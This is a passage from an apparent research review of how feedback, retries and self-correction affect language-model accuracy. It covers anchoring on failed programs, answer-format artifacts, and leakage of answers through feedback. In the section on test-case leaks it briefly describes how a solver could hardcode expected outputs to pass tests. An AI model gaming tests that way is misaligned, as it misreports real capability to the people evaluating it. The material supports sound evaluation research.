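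| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model gained 12.2 points over its first attempt with test output and 18.3 points with fresh samples, so the feedback-specific gain was −6.1 points. The model fixed about 28% of its failures with test output and about 42% by starting again. At 7B, fresh samples and all the kinds of feedback were statistically tied.

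Test output never significantly beat the bare notice, with differences of 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The 2.6-point difference, at 3B, is about ten tasks, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The result is still surprising because the output came from the same tests that decided the score and included expected values, so any leak should have favoured the models that saw the output.

Fresh samples also used the fewest tokens at every model size. Verma reports that they used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens than reflection. Compared with plain test output, they needed about half as many output tokens at 1.5B and only about 10% fewer at the two larger sizes. Around half of the total gain came in the first two retries, so a developer could stop there and avoid most of the token use.

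### Anchoring in code

Verma attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of a solver to stay close to an earlier answer it can see. To measure anchoring, Verma compared the text of each program with the previous one, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model saw its failed program than with fresh samples. Only 2–14% of fresh samples were nearly identical to the previous program (similarity above 0.95), compared with 33–68% of retries where the model saw its own code. Reflection reduced the similarity somewhat, and it did best or tied for best among the three conditions that showed the failed program.

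Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt to check whether extra code alone distracts small models. The examples made no significant difference, and the results ruled out an effect of more than 3.5 points in either direction. This suggests that the model's own failed program causes the harm. The check is imperfect because the examples were correct programs added before the first attempt, while the harm appeared on retries.

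The main experiment had used compressed weights, so Verma then repeated it with an uncompressed version of the 1.5B model. Verma also repeated it with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company. The penalty for showing the failed program appeared every time. In the table, the penalty is the result with fresh samples minus the result with the bare notice. The last column, calculated from Verma's figures, is the penalty divided by the share of tasks the model failed at first, since only those tasks get a retry.

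| Model | First accuracy | Penalty (points) | Penalty per 100 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The penalty in points is smaller for models with higher first accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that capability determines the penalty, because a better model's failed program is a better starting point. But part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a model that fails fewer tasks has fewer retries in which to lose points. Per failed task, the 1.3B and 3B models had the same penalty, even though one solved 20% of tasks at first and the other 60%. The 3B and 6.7B models had almost the same first accuracy, and the larger one had a smaller penalty. Size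 may therefore matter more than Verma's correlation suggests, though six configurations are too few to tell.

### Does the content of the feedback matter?

İşcan examined the parts of the feedback message in more detail, using the 290 cases of repeated failure and models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In every condition, the model could write four new programs per case. A case counted as solved if one of them passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

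| Added to the task prompt | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sample) | 26 |
| Failed program, "failed" notice and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| "Failed" notice alone | 23 |
| Failed tests alone | 15 |
| Failed program, "failed" notice and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program and "failed" notice | 8 |

The content of the feedback did matter here. With the same failed program in the prompt, the model produced 26 solutions when given real test failures and 11 when given generic advice in the same layout. But the test failures only made up for the harm of showing the program, and the total was no higher than with fresh samples. An experimenter who used the generic advice as the only control would have reported that feedback more than doubled the number of solutions.

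Anchoring to the old program can't fully explain the harm, because prompting with the failed tests but without the program also gave worse results than a fresh sample. The advantage of real tests over generic advice still needs confirmation. In a separate sample of 60 cases, generic advice was ahead by two.

A month later, *Form, Not Content* (İşcan, 2026) turned this kind of comparison into a rule with two gates, fixed before the experiment. Feedback passes the signal gate if it raises the number of tasks solved far enough above a baseline, and the content gate if it also raises that number far enough above each placebo. Feedback that passes only the signal gate may be working through its form, so the experimenter does not attribute the gain to its content.

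The test used a 1.5B model on 40 hard programming tasks, again with four programs per condition. The model solved 7 tasks at baseline and 10 when the prompt included real information about the errors. It solved 12 with a placebo that had the same layout but no error information, and 8 with a placebo that had error information from a different task. Real information therefore passed the signal gate, which required a lead of three tasks over the baseline, but failed the content gate, which required a lead of five over both placebos.

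The result depends on the choice of placebo. With real information, the model solved two fewer tasks than with the empty message and two more than with the mismatched one, perhaps because the mismatched message misled it with errors from another task. The baseline was the same prompt-writing system with its learning switched off during the run, rather than a plain retry. Only six to eight tasks had different outcomes in each comparison, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. İşcan therefore does not treat the result as evidence that real and placebo feedback are equally good. The rule is more valuable than this first result because it stops an experimenter from crediting the content of feedback that has beaten only a weak baseline.

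### A task where the content clearly helped

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports a very different result for models translating written requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for how a system must behave over time. One requirement was that a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote a formula that only required the blind to be closed at some point in those five minutes. The system translated the formula back into English, compared it with the requirement, and replied that the blind "must stay closed throughout the next 5 minutes". The model then correctly replaced the operator for "at some point" with the one for "always".

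To test whether the content of such replies mattered, Ye and Yin replaced them with a generic message telling the model that the formula was incorrect and to try again. Each model had up to ten rounds in each condition.

| Model | Generic retry | Informative feedback | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% | 44.0% | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.0% | 98.0% | 10.0 |
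| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 99.5% | 9.6 |

The program that wrote the feedback never saw the reference formula, so it could not copy the answer. But 43 of the 500 requirements in the full set (8.6%) left out something essential, such as a time limit, and for these the program saw a version completed by an expert, which the models did not see. Retrying alone could not have supplied the missing detail. If such requirements were equally common in the subset used for this comparison, they could account for most of the gain for the two strongest models, but not for the 26 points gained by the smaller ones.

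The experiment also had no control that sampled fresh answers without the earlier attempts in context. Both conditions kept those attempts, and small models sometimes got stuck on an earlier formula. In one case the 3B model repeated the same incomplete formula from the fourth round to the tenth, despite specific feedback each time. If getting stuck also held back the generic retries, ten fresh samples might have scored higher than those retries, and the advantage of informative feedback over starting again would be smaller than the difference in the table.

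### Why the results differ

Neither the choice of control nor model size explains why Verma's results differ from those of Ye and Yin. Both experiments compared informative feedback with a bare statement that the answer was wrong, and the difference was at most 2.6 points in one and at least 9.6 in the other. Both also tested 3B and 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family, although Verma used the versions specialised for programming.

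The kind of message is a more likely reason. Test output shows that a program returned the wrong value for some input, but the solver still has to find the fault. The feedback on the formulas named the misunderstanding in plain language, and changing a single operator was sometimes enough to fix the formula. Small models may be able to carry out a correction that they can't work out themselves. A model can be too small to benefit much, though, since a 0.5B model in the same study improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, despite receiving an average of more than eight messages per requirement.

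How much a retry helps also depends on the task. In the 100-question example, fresh samples can eventually solve the 40 uncertain questions, but never the 20 beyond the solver. If a model misreads a requirement the same way every time, or the requirement leaves out a number, more attempts will not help, and this is where feedback can help most. Fresh samples work better on short programming tasks, because a model's attempts vary and the tests identify any that work.

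*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on new information with much stronger models. On one benchmark, each answer had to meet a list of requirements that the solver could not see, and the researchers measured the share of initially missed requirements that the best later attempt met. That share was 36.5% with independent retries and 34.4% when the solver was told only that its answer had failed. Comments from a feedback model that had not seen the list did no better, at 36.8%, but comments from one that had seen it raised the share to 73.8%. This last figure is evidence for the value of knowing the requirements rather than for the feedback model's skill.

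Their programming results show that seeing a failed program does not harm every model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when it saw its failed programs and a notice that they had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. For two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the notice changed the score by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet never did. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why its code failed. Ruling out failed approaches may also contribute, because a model that makes the same mistake on most independent attempts can gain a lot from learning that it is a mistake.

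## Can a repaired answer format look like a corrected answer?

A second turn can also raise a solver's score when its answer has not changed. Suppose the solver correctly works out that a jacket costs $54 but reaches its length limit before writing the final line. The grading program finds no answer and marks the reply wrong. After the feedback model comments, the solver writes a shorter reply that ends in "$54", and the experimenter counts it as a correction.

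### How a program reads an answer

Solvers usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a grading program has to find the answer in free text. The prompt typically asks for a marked final line, such as a number after four hash signs. The program looks for the marker, removes dollar signs and commas from the text after it, and compares the result with the answer key. Some programs then try other rules, such as taking the last number in the reply. If the program finds no usable answer, the result is an extraction failure, which most programs score as a wrong answer.

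The rule used to extract answers can greatly change the measured accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same Qwen3-8B replies to the 1,319 GSM8K questions in three ways. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, and taking the number after the marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases like "the answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

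Small differences in how answers are written can cause failures. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely used rule that can misread French and German numbers because it treats a full stop as the decimal point. Failure rates can also differ widely within one family of models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the program could not read 97.6% of the 1.7B EuroLLM model's answers on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, but it could read nearly all of the 9B version's.

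Length limits cause the same problem. Verma changed only the maximum number of tokens in a reply and got these scores on GSM8K:

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

On a subset of 512 questions, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and made no right answers wrong. No feedback was involved, but in a table of corrections and losses this would look like the result of very effective feedback.

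Reasoning models are especially likely to be cut off before they reach the answer line, because they write a long block of working first. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this can happen when their output limit is copied from an ordinary model.

### Splitting the net gain

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate these effects by checking whether the program could read each answer before and after revision. They count unreadable answers as wrong, as an ordinary grading program would. The net gain then splits exactly into three terms:

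net gain = change among pairs where both answers are readable + gains from answers that become readable − losses from answers that become unreadable

Suppose a solver answers 100 questions twice:

| First answer | Second answer | Questions | What happens | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | 80 | 3 corrected, 2 spoiled | +1 |
| Unreadable | Readable | 12 | 9 are right | +9 |
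| Readable | Unreadable | 3 | 2 had been right | −2 |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | 5 | Wrong both times | 0 |

If 55 first answers were right, the score rises by eight points to 63, but only one of those points comes from pairs where both answers can be read. The correction rate also falls, from 27% (12 of 45) over all questions to 11% (3 of 27) among the readable pairs.

The split doesn't show whether an unreadable answer was right in content. Some of the 9 newly right answers may be real corrections, and some of the 2 lost ones may be real mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore give a range for the true change in content. In this example it runs from −1, if all 9 were already right and both losses were real, to +10, if all 9 were real corrections and both losses were only formatting. The true range is wider, because three of the 12 newly readable answers are wrong and may have been right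 the first time.

### What happened in 29 comparisons

Chen and colleagues applied the split to self-correction, with no outside feedback. They tested four Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its own reply up to twice, without being told whether it was right. The main results cover 29 cells, each a combination of one model, one test and one wording of the review request. Most cells had 200 to 400 questions.

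These five cells show the range of results, in percentage points (rounding affects some sums). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and TriviaQA questions have short factual answers.

| Model and test | Net gain | Both readable | Became readable | Became unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
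| Qwen 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The 2B model's score on MMLU rose by 8 points even though, among pairs where both answers were readable, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the 12 cells where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was usually larger than the change among readable pairs, by a median of 5.5 points. TriviaQA is an exception, since nearly all of its gain came from readable answers that changed.

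Grading errors distort the net gain only if they affect the two turns differently. On competition mathematics, the grading program compared answers as text and rejected some correct answers written in a different form. When Chen and colleagues regraded the readable pairs with algebra software, about 28% of them changed from wrong to right. The net gain stayed the same to three decimal places because the program had made the same mistakes in both turns.

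### Two prompt setups

The first prompts that Chen and colleagues used had two faults. They showed the answer format with a placeholder, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in, and the review request led models to redo the whole solution and run out of tokens. The repaired prompts gave a worked example of the format, asked for a brief review and allowed more tokens. Eight cells have results under both setups. Here are the four in which a loss became a gain or a gain became a loss:

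| Model and test | Old prompts: net gain | Of which format | New prompts: net gain | Of which format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| Qwen 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

In the first three rows, the format effect accounts for essentially all of the change in revision's apparent effect between the old and new prompts. Revision seemed to do harm with the old prompts because the second answer was more often unreadable than the first, and it seemed to help with the new ones because most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers.

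The ARC row doesn't fit, because the change among readable pairs went from +4.4 to −4.7 while the format effect moved the other way. The old ARC figures are unreliable because the program could record any stand-alone letter in the reasoning as the chosen option. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the new prompts could also have changed how the models reasoned, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

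### Forcing an answer out of finished reasoning

To test this more directly, Chen and colleagues kept the text the models had written in both turns. They added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and blocked every token except the valid option letters, or digits and number punctuation for arithmetic. This made every answer readable in the 14 cells they tested. If format repair had produced the original gain, the gain should shrink towards the change among readable pairs.

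Most of the gap between the gain and the change among readable pairs closed. On MMLU, the 9B model's gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, while the change among readable pairs was 0.7, so 67% of the gap closed. The median closure was 71%. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the cells behind this median, but 71% matches the median for the six cells in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. Closure in those six ranged from 55% to 85%.

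Lucky guesses could explain some of that drop in the gain. A model that hasn't reached an answer but is forced to pick one of four letters will be right about a quarter of the time by chance. About 20% of the 9B model's first answers on MMLU were unreadable, so guessing could account for up to 5 of the 9.2 points by which the gain fell. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the forced answer is a new, if minimal, response and may not be the answer the model already had.

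Chen and colleagues also took the 4B model's unreadable first replies on GSM8K and had the model continue them from "Therefore, my final answer is" for at most 32 tokens. This probe produced the right answer 63.5% of the time, while the full two-round review did so for only 19.2% of the same questions. Guessing is not a plausible explanation for the probe's score, because GSM8K answers are numbers. With the same model, the probe did worse than the review on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so the review probably did more than repair the format there. Chen and colleagues treat the probe as exploratory, partly because they changed how they read its output after seeing failures.

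Gains of about 5 points on MMLU also remained in the forced-answer test for both the 4B and 9B models. Either some unreadable answers were really corrected, or the forced answers recovered more than was in the text. A reply cut off halfway through its reasoning is also hard to classify, because the second turn lets the solver finish, which is more than a change of format but isn't the correction of a mistake.

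### How far the result reaches

A pair enters the readable group only if the second answer is readable, so the revision itself affects which pairs count. If solvers write longer replies when they reach a different answer, and those replies are cut off more often, the group will contain too few real changes. The three-term sum is still exact, but the readable-pair term does not isolate the effect of revision on reasoning.

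Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Net gains in these five cells ranged from 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the readable-pair change was zero in all five. This is weak evidence about large models in general. Between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and four of the five cells exceeded the 25% limit that the main study used to exclude unreliable data. Access problems also stopped one test at 153 of 200 questions and prevented another altogether. These models write long answers and probably needed more tokens.

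Format repair matters much less in some other experiments. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, fixes to extraction errors made up 3.5% of five models' successful self-corrections, compared with 28.6% for formula errors and 25.1% for calculation errors. Experimenters therefore have to measure the format effect in each setup rather than assume it explains most of a gain.

### When another model gives the feedback

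The models in Chen and colleagues' study reviewed their own work after a general request to check it. A separate feedback model could correct many more real mistakes, so the near-zero changes among pairs with two readable answers cannot be generalized to that setting. The same method of counting changes still applies, because it uses only the two answers and the answer key.

A feedback model can also repair the format more effectively than a general review, by telling the solver that its final line is missing. A retry control accounts only for the format repairs that the solver would have made without feedback. In their mathematics experiments, Cupiał and colleagues sensibly repeat the required answer format in both the feedback prompt and the retry prompt. But on ARC-AGI1, a set of grid puzzles, their feedback model receives a report that includes any failure to read the solver's answer.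 The feedback model can tell the solver about the failure, while a solver in the retry control gets no such message.

Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump at the second attempt may be a formatting artifact, but they do not measure format repair separately. This matters for one of their grid-puzzle results. Subtracting the reported gains from the final scores gives Gemma4-31B a first-attempt accuracy of 10.5% in the retry control and 53.3% with self-feedback. The solver had not yet received any feedback, and the difference is far too large to be chance over 400 puzzles. Unreadable or cut-off answers could be the cause, though the paper doesn't explain it. Most of the gap between the final scores, 21.5% and 74.8%, was already there at the first attempt, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to feedback.

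Starting every condition from the same first answers avoids this. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the solver answers each problem once and every reviewing model sees that solution. The paper treats unreadable reviews as acceptances and reports how often they occur in each condition.

When real feedback and the retry control start from the same first answers, an experimenter can compute the three terms for each and subtract the control's terms from the feedback's. If the difference is mainly in answers that became readable, the feedback may only have reminded the solver how to present its answer. Such a reminder can be useful in deployment, but a better prompt or grading program would probably achieve the same result with less computation.

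Format is less likely to explain errors that remain after many rounds of feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of Claude 3.7 up to ten attempts, with feedback from a model that had the correct answer. On four tests, a category that included both ambiguous questions and right answers in the wrong format made up 0% to 7.4% of the remaining errors. These percentages exclude any format errors that Claude fixed in earlier rounds, which are the ones that would inflate the gain.

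### Constrained output

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the required format, so the program can always read a completed answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right letter, a 20% chance of giving a wrong one and a 20% chance of writing something unreadable. Blocking the unreadable options raises its chance of being right to 60/80, or 75%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Constrained Decoding* that, with the prompt and reasoning held fixed, the constraint cannot lower expected accuracy as long as it permits the right answer.

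The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when a model had to write its reflections in a fixed structure, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). One way around this, proposed in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer.

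The constraint can raise accuracy by itself, so an experimenter needs to use it in both turns and in every condition. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that the constraint can't help a solver that runs out of tokens before starting its answer.

### Enough tokens, and readability in both turns

Verma recommends setting the token limit by raising it on a separate set of questions until almost no replies are cut off and the score stops rising. On GSM8K, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply only from 290 tokens to 293. Reasoning models can need a much higher limit. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, one 30B model reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens in 13% of its replies. The second turn needs its own check, since a request to reconsider can produce a longer reply than the original question did.

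Reporting the share of unreadable answers in each turn lets readers see the most that format repair could add to the score, which is the share of first answers that were unreadable. If that share is 2%, format repair can explain at most 2 points of a 10-point gain. *GTA* (2026), a study of graph problems, uses similar reasoning. Its programs cut off 1.2% of replies and failed to extract an answer from 0.8%, too few to explain differences of 3.8 to 7.0 points between systems.

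*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable replies out of its accuracy figure. This is risky in a feedback experiment because the first and second scores could cover different questions. It is safer to keep every question, score unreadable answers as wrong and publish the four groups of pairs, so that readers can calculate the three terms themselves.

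## How do answers leak through feedback, and how can leaks be found?

A solver can also raise its score by copying an answer from the feedback. Whether this spoils an experiment depends on how the feedback model got the answer and on what the experimenter wants to show.

### What counts as a leak

An answer leak can happen when the feedback model has the answer key in its prompt. On the jacket question, such a model can pass on $54 without solving anything. A model without the key has to work out $54 itself, so if it states the answer, it has given real help that a user without the key could also get.

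The same copied answer can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another:

| Claim | "$54" from a feedback model without the key | "$54" from a feedback model with the key |
|---|---|---|
| This feedback model improves answers in deployment | Valid evidence | Invalid, because nobody has the key in deployment |
| The solver can finish a problem after a hint | Invalid, because the solver only copied | Invalid, because the solver only copied |
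| The feedback model can solve the problem | Valid evidence | Invalid, because it had the answer |

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that write hints for a larger model, which then answers multiple-choice questions about photographs. One hint writer had no special training and never saw the correct answers. It was told not to reveal an answer, yet 72 of its 1,145 hints (6.3%) clearly favoured one option. These hints look like leaks, but they contained the writer's own guesses, which could be wrong.

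An experimenter needs a record of what the feedback model saw, including anything a program computed from the answer key. For example, Cupiał and colleagues give their feedback models reports on grid puzzles, which can include how the solver's attempt differs from the hidden target grid. A feedback model that passes those details on to the solver reveals part of the key.

### How answers get through

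The most obvious leak is feedback that states the answer, which it can do in many ways. On the jacket question, "fifty-four dollars", "six times nine" and "you were two dollars short" all reveal the answer.

A message can also supply the decisive step and leave the solver only routine work. Cupiał and colleagues print an exchange about a grid puzzle whose output is four copies of a coloured shape arranged in a cross. The solver had worked out the arrangement but reflected two of the copies instead of rotating them. The feedback model replied with the correct rotation for all four arms and the resulting block sizes, and the solver then produced the right grid. The feedback model had not received the target grid, so this was real help. But these puzzles are meant to test whether a solver can infer the rule from a few examples, and the message gave it the whole rule. The success shows that the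 solver can carry out a rule, which is easier than finding one.

On multiple-choice questions, feedback can reveal the answer by ruling out the alternatives. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback for 321 high school students answering seven biology questions. GPT-5 wrote 222 feedback messages in six styles, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The researchers read them all and judged that 29 (13%) gave it away indirectly. One question asked students to match causes with effects, and the feedback explained enough of the pairs to leave only one possible option.

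Thorough messages leaked most often. Nine of the 37 messages that listed concrete revision steps gave the answer away, as did nine of the 37 that covered every step of the logic. None of the 37 messages that added background knowledge did. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) scored hints from 18 open models and found a similar trade-off between how informative the hints were and how much they leaked. Their questions have one- or two-word answers, like "fungus", and no method to teach, so any hint that helps must bring the solver closer to the word itself.

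Feedback on programs can leak answers through test cases. If a message includes a failed input and its expected output, the solver can add a line that returns that output for that input, and the program will pass the test without being correct in general. Cupiał and colleagues score programs on at most 16 tests and give feedback up to nine times, with details of the first failed test if available. If each message revealed a different expected output, the solver could receive the answers to more than half of the tests. İşcan guarded against this by also requiring programs to pass tests withheld from the solver.

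Software faults can leak answers too. Cupiał and colleagues let the feedback model reason privately before it writes its message, and a program then forwards only the part marked as feedback to the solver. If the program can't find the markers, it forwards everything. The solver may therefore receive private reasoning that contains the answer when a feedback model with the answer key omits the markers.

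An answer can also leak over several messages. Suppose the answer is a word in an unfamiliar language. The first message corrects the ending of the solver's attempt, the second corrects the prefix, and the third corrects a vowel. After three rounds the solver has the answer, but a detector that checks one message at a time would miss the leak because no single message reveals the whole word.

### Keeping only the hints that worked

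Experimenters often generate many hints and keep those after which the solver succeeded. This is a sensible way to collect training data, but it increases the share of leaks. Suppose 5 of 100 hints contain the answer and always work, while the other 95 work 20% of the time. The experimenter keeps 5 leaks and 19 real hints, so leaks rise from 5% of all hints to 21% of those kept.

Hou and colleagues use two GPT-5 prompts to build their training data. The first receives the image, the question, the correct answer with an explanation, and the solver's wrong answer, and proposes a hint. The second edits the hint to remove leaks and other faults. The solver then tries the question with the hint, for up to three rounds, and only hints that lead to a right answer go into the training set. The editing prompt called for changes to 8.4% of first proposals, and 2.6% of all proposals still failed its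 checks and were dropped. Both figures include hints rejected for sounding too certain or having the wrong form, so they aren't leak rates.

Training a model on a solver's success can also encourage it to supply answers instead of advice. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes up to ten ideas for a hard mathematics problem, and a larger, frozen solver makes 128 attempts based on them. The small model is rewarded when attempts succeed. After training, at least one attempt was right on 39.2% of 1,000 new hard problems, compared with 19.0% for 128 attempts without ideas. The small model is given only the problem, so it can't leak the answer key. But the reward doesn't distinguish a good strategy from a final answer presented as an idea. Under one of the paper's two reward formulas, a list of ten candidate answers would earn full reward if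 the solver copied the right one.

### Searching the text for the answer

The simplest detector searches each message for the reference answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) used one on hints for grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The feedback models, two sizes of Llama, saw the question, the solver's wrong solution and the correct answer, and were told not to reveal the answer. The detector flagged a hint if the answer appeared in it as a separate number.

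It found the answer in hints for 0.06% to 8.3% of questions, depending on the languages, models and prompts. The highest rate came from the smaller feedback model with prompts in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, while the larger model's rate never exceeded 2.2%. With English prompts, however, the larger model leaked more often than the smaller one in every comparison.

These rates understate how often hints leaked, because Tonga and colleagues divide by all the questions, while the feedback model wrote hints only for those the solver got wrong. The 8.3% is 83 leaked hints for 1,000 questions. If the solver had answered 300 of those questions correctly at first, the rate would be 83 of 700 hints, or about 12%.

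For two of their prompt strategies, Tonga and colleagues also report the share of hints leading to a correction that leaked the answer, which is a more useful figure. It was close to zero for most languages and above 2% for Thai and Swahili. This share limits how much of the improvement could come from copying leaked answers, so leaks probably did not matter much in that experiment.

Exact matching flags harmless text when the answer appears for another reason, such as the "2" in "check step 2". It also misses answers written in words, in another script's digits or as an unfinished sum, and any feedback that reveals the answer by ruling out the alternatives. A low match rate is therefore evidence only that few messages quoted the answer.

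Masking uses the same search as exact matching but replaces the answer with a blank and keeps the rest of the message. It has the same failures as exact matching, and the remaining text can still reveal the answer. For example, "Take 10% off $60 to get [blank]" leaves the solver only one subtraction to do. If the answer is a small number, masking may also remove harmless uses of that number that the solver needs to follow the advice.

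A stricter version cuts the message off just before the answer first appears. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) applies this to reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers. The researchers gave parts of traces from 12 models to weaker models and ranked the traces by how well the weaker models then answered. When they used only the text before the first correct answer, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals. Explicit answers therefore didn't determine which traces were most useful. But a stable ranking doesn't show how much of each score came from leaks, since all the scores could fall together. The remaining text may also include the decisive step.

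### Judging models and human readers

A judging model can detect paraphrases and strong hints that a text search would miss. Cupiał and colleagues gave such a model the reference solution, the solver's answer and the feedback message, and asked whether the feedback had leaked confidential information that "trivially helped the student solve the problem". They paired every feedback model in their study with the same solver, Gemma4-26B, on olympiad mathematics and on Linguini, a set of language puzzles.

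The judging model flagged no more than 5% of messages as revealing the answer. The rate was lower for feedback models without access to answers than for those given the answer or the full solution, and the differences were largest for smaller feedback models. When a model had no access, a flagged message either contained an answer the model had worked out itself or was a false alarm. Subtracting the rate without access from the rate with access therefore gives a better estimate of how often feedback leaked the supplied answer.

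This detector is only as reliable as its judge. One judge may label a step trivial help and another may label it ordinary teaching, and Linguini puzzles are hard enough that the judge may miss how much a hint reveals. The detector's results need checking against human labels, including labels for some messages it did not flag. Human readers like those in the biology study can follow a chain of elimination, but they are slow and disagree about where a hint becomes an answer.

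### Guessing the answer from the hint

Hou and colleagues test whether a program can guess the answer from the hint, which spares them from defining what counts as a giveaway. Their final hint writer, a model with 4 billion parameters, receives only the image, the question and the name of the solver. But it learned from hints written by a model that had access to the answers, so it could have learned to point to the right option. With its hints, the three main solvers scored 3.8 to 7.7 points higher on A-OKVQA, the set of photograph questions used for training and testing.

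Researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to pick the right option from the hint and the four options, without the image or the question. They left out the question because a solver that knows it can use a good hint to work out the answer, which is what hints are for. If a probe succeeds without the question, the hint must contain a clue to the answer.

The probe also needs a control, because right options may tend to be longer or more common than wrong ones, and a probe could then beat 25% without any hint. Hou and colleagues therefore trained matching probes on the options alone. Two of their three designs put a simple linear classifier or a small neural network on top of a fixed language encoder, and the third trained the encoder too. They trained the probes on the training questions, tested them on the 1,145 test questions and averaged three runs.

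| Probe | Options only | With hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku | With hints for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | With hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed encoder | 24.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Neural network, fixed encoder | 25.7% | 23.6% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Trained encoder | 27.4% | 28.6% | 23.9% | 30.5% |

Adding the hint never significantly improved on the options alone. The largest difference was 3.1 points, for the trained encoder with GPT-5 Nano's hints. The 95% interval for that result runs from 22.9% to 37.3%, so the test can't rule out a moderate leak.

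The probes may also have been too weak. Each hint had to contrast two plausible alternatives. In all three examples that Hou and colleagues print, the hint names the right option and the solver's earlier wrong one, as in "Tractor vs bike" for a question whose answer was "tractor". A reader who noticed this pattern could discard the other two options and guess right half the time. These examples were chosen to show successful repairs, so the pattern may be much rarer in the full set. But a small classifier that compresses the hint and options into a single list of numbers could easily fail to learn to match words in the hint to words in the options. Counting how often the hint names the right option would be a simple additional check.

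### Stronger readers and wrong guesses

Hou and colleagues also ran a stronger test than the probes, in which the solvers themselves read the question, options and hint but did not see the image. The table compares the solvers' accuracy on A-OKVQA in this test with their ordinary results.

| Solver | No image, no hint | No image, hint | Image, no hint | Image and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.8% | 53.2% | 78.3% | 84.3% |
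| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49.0% | 53.5% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50.7% | 54.4% | 84.4% | 88.1% |

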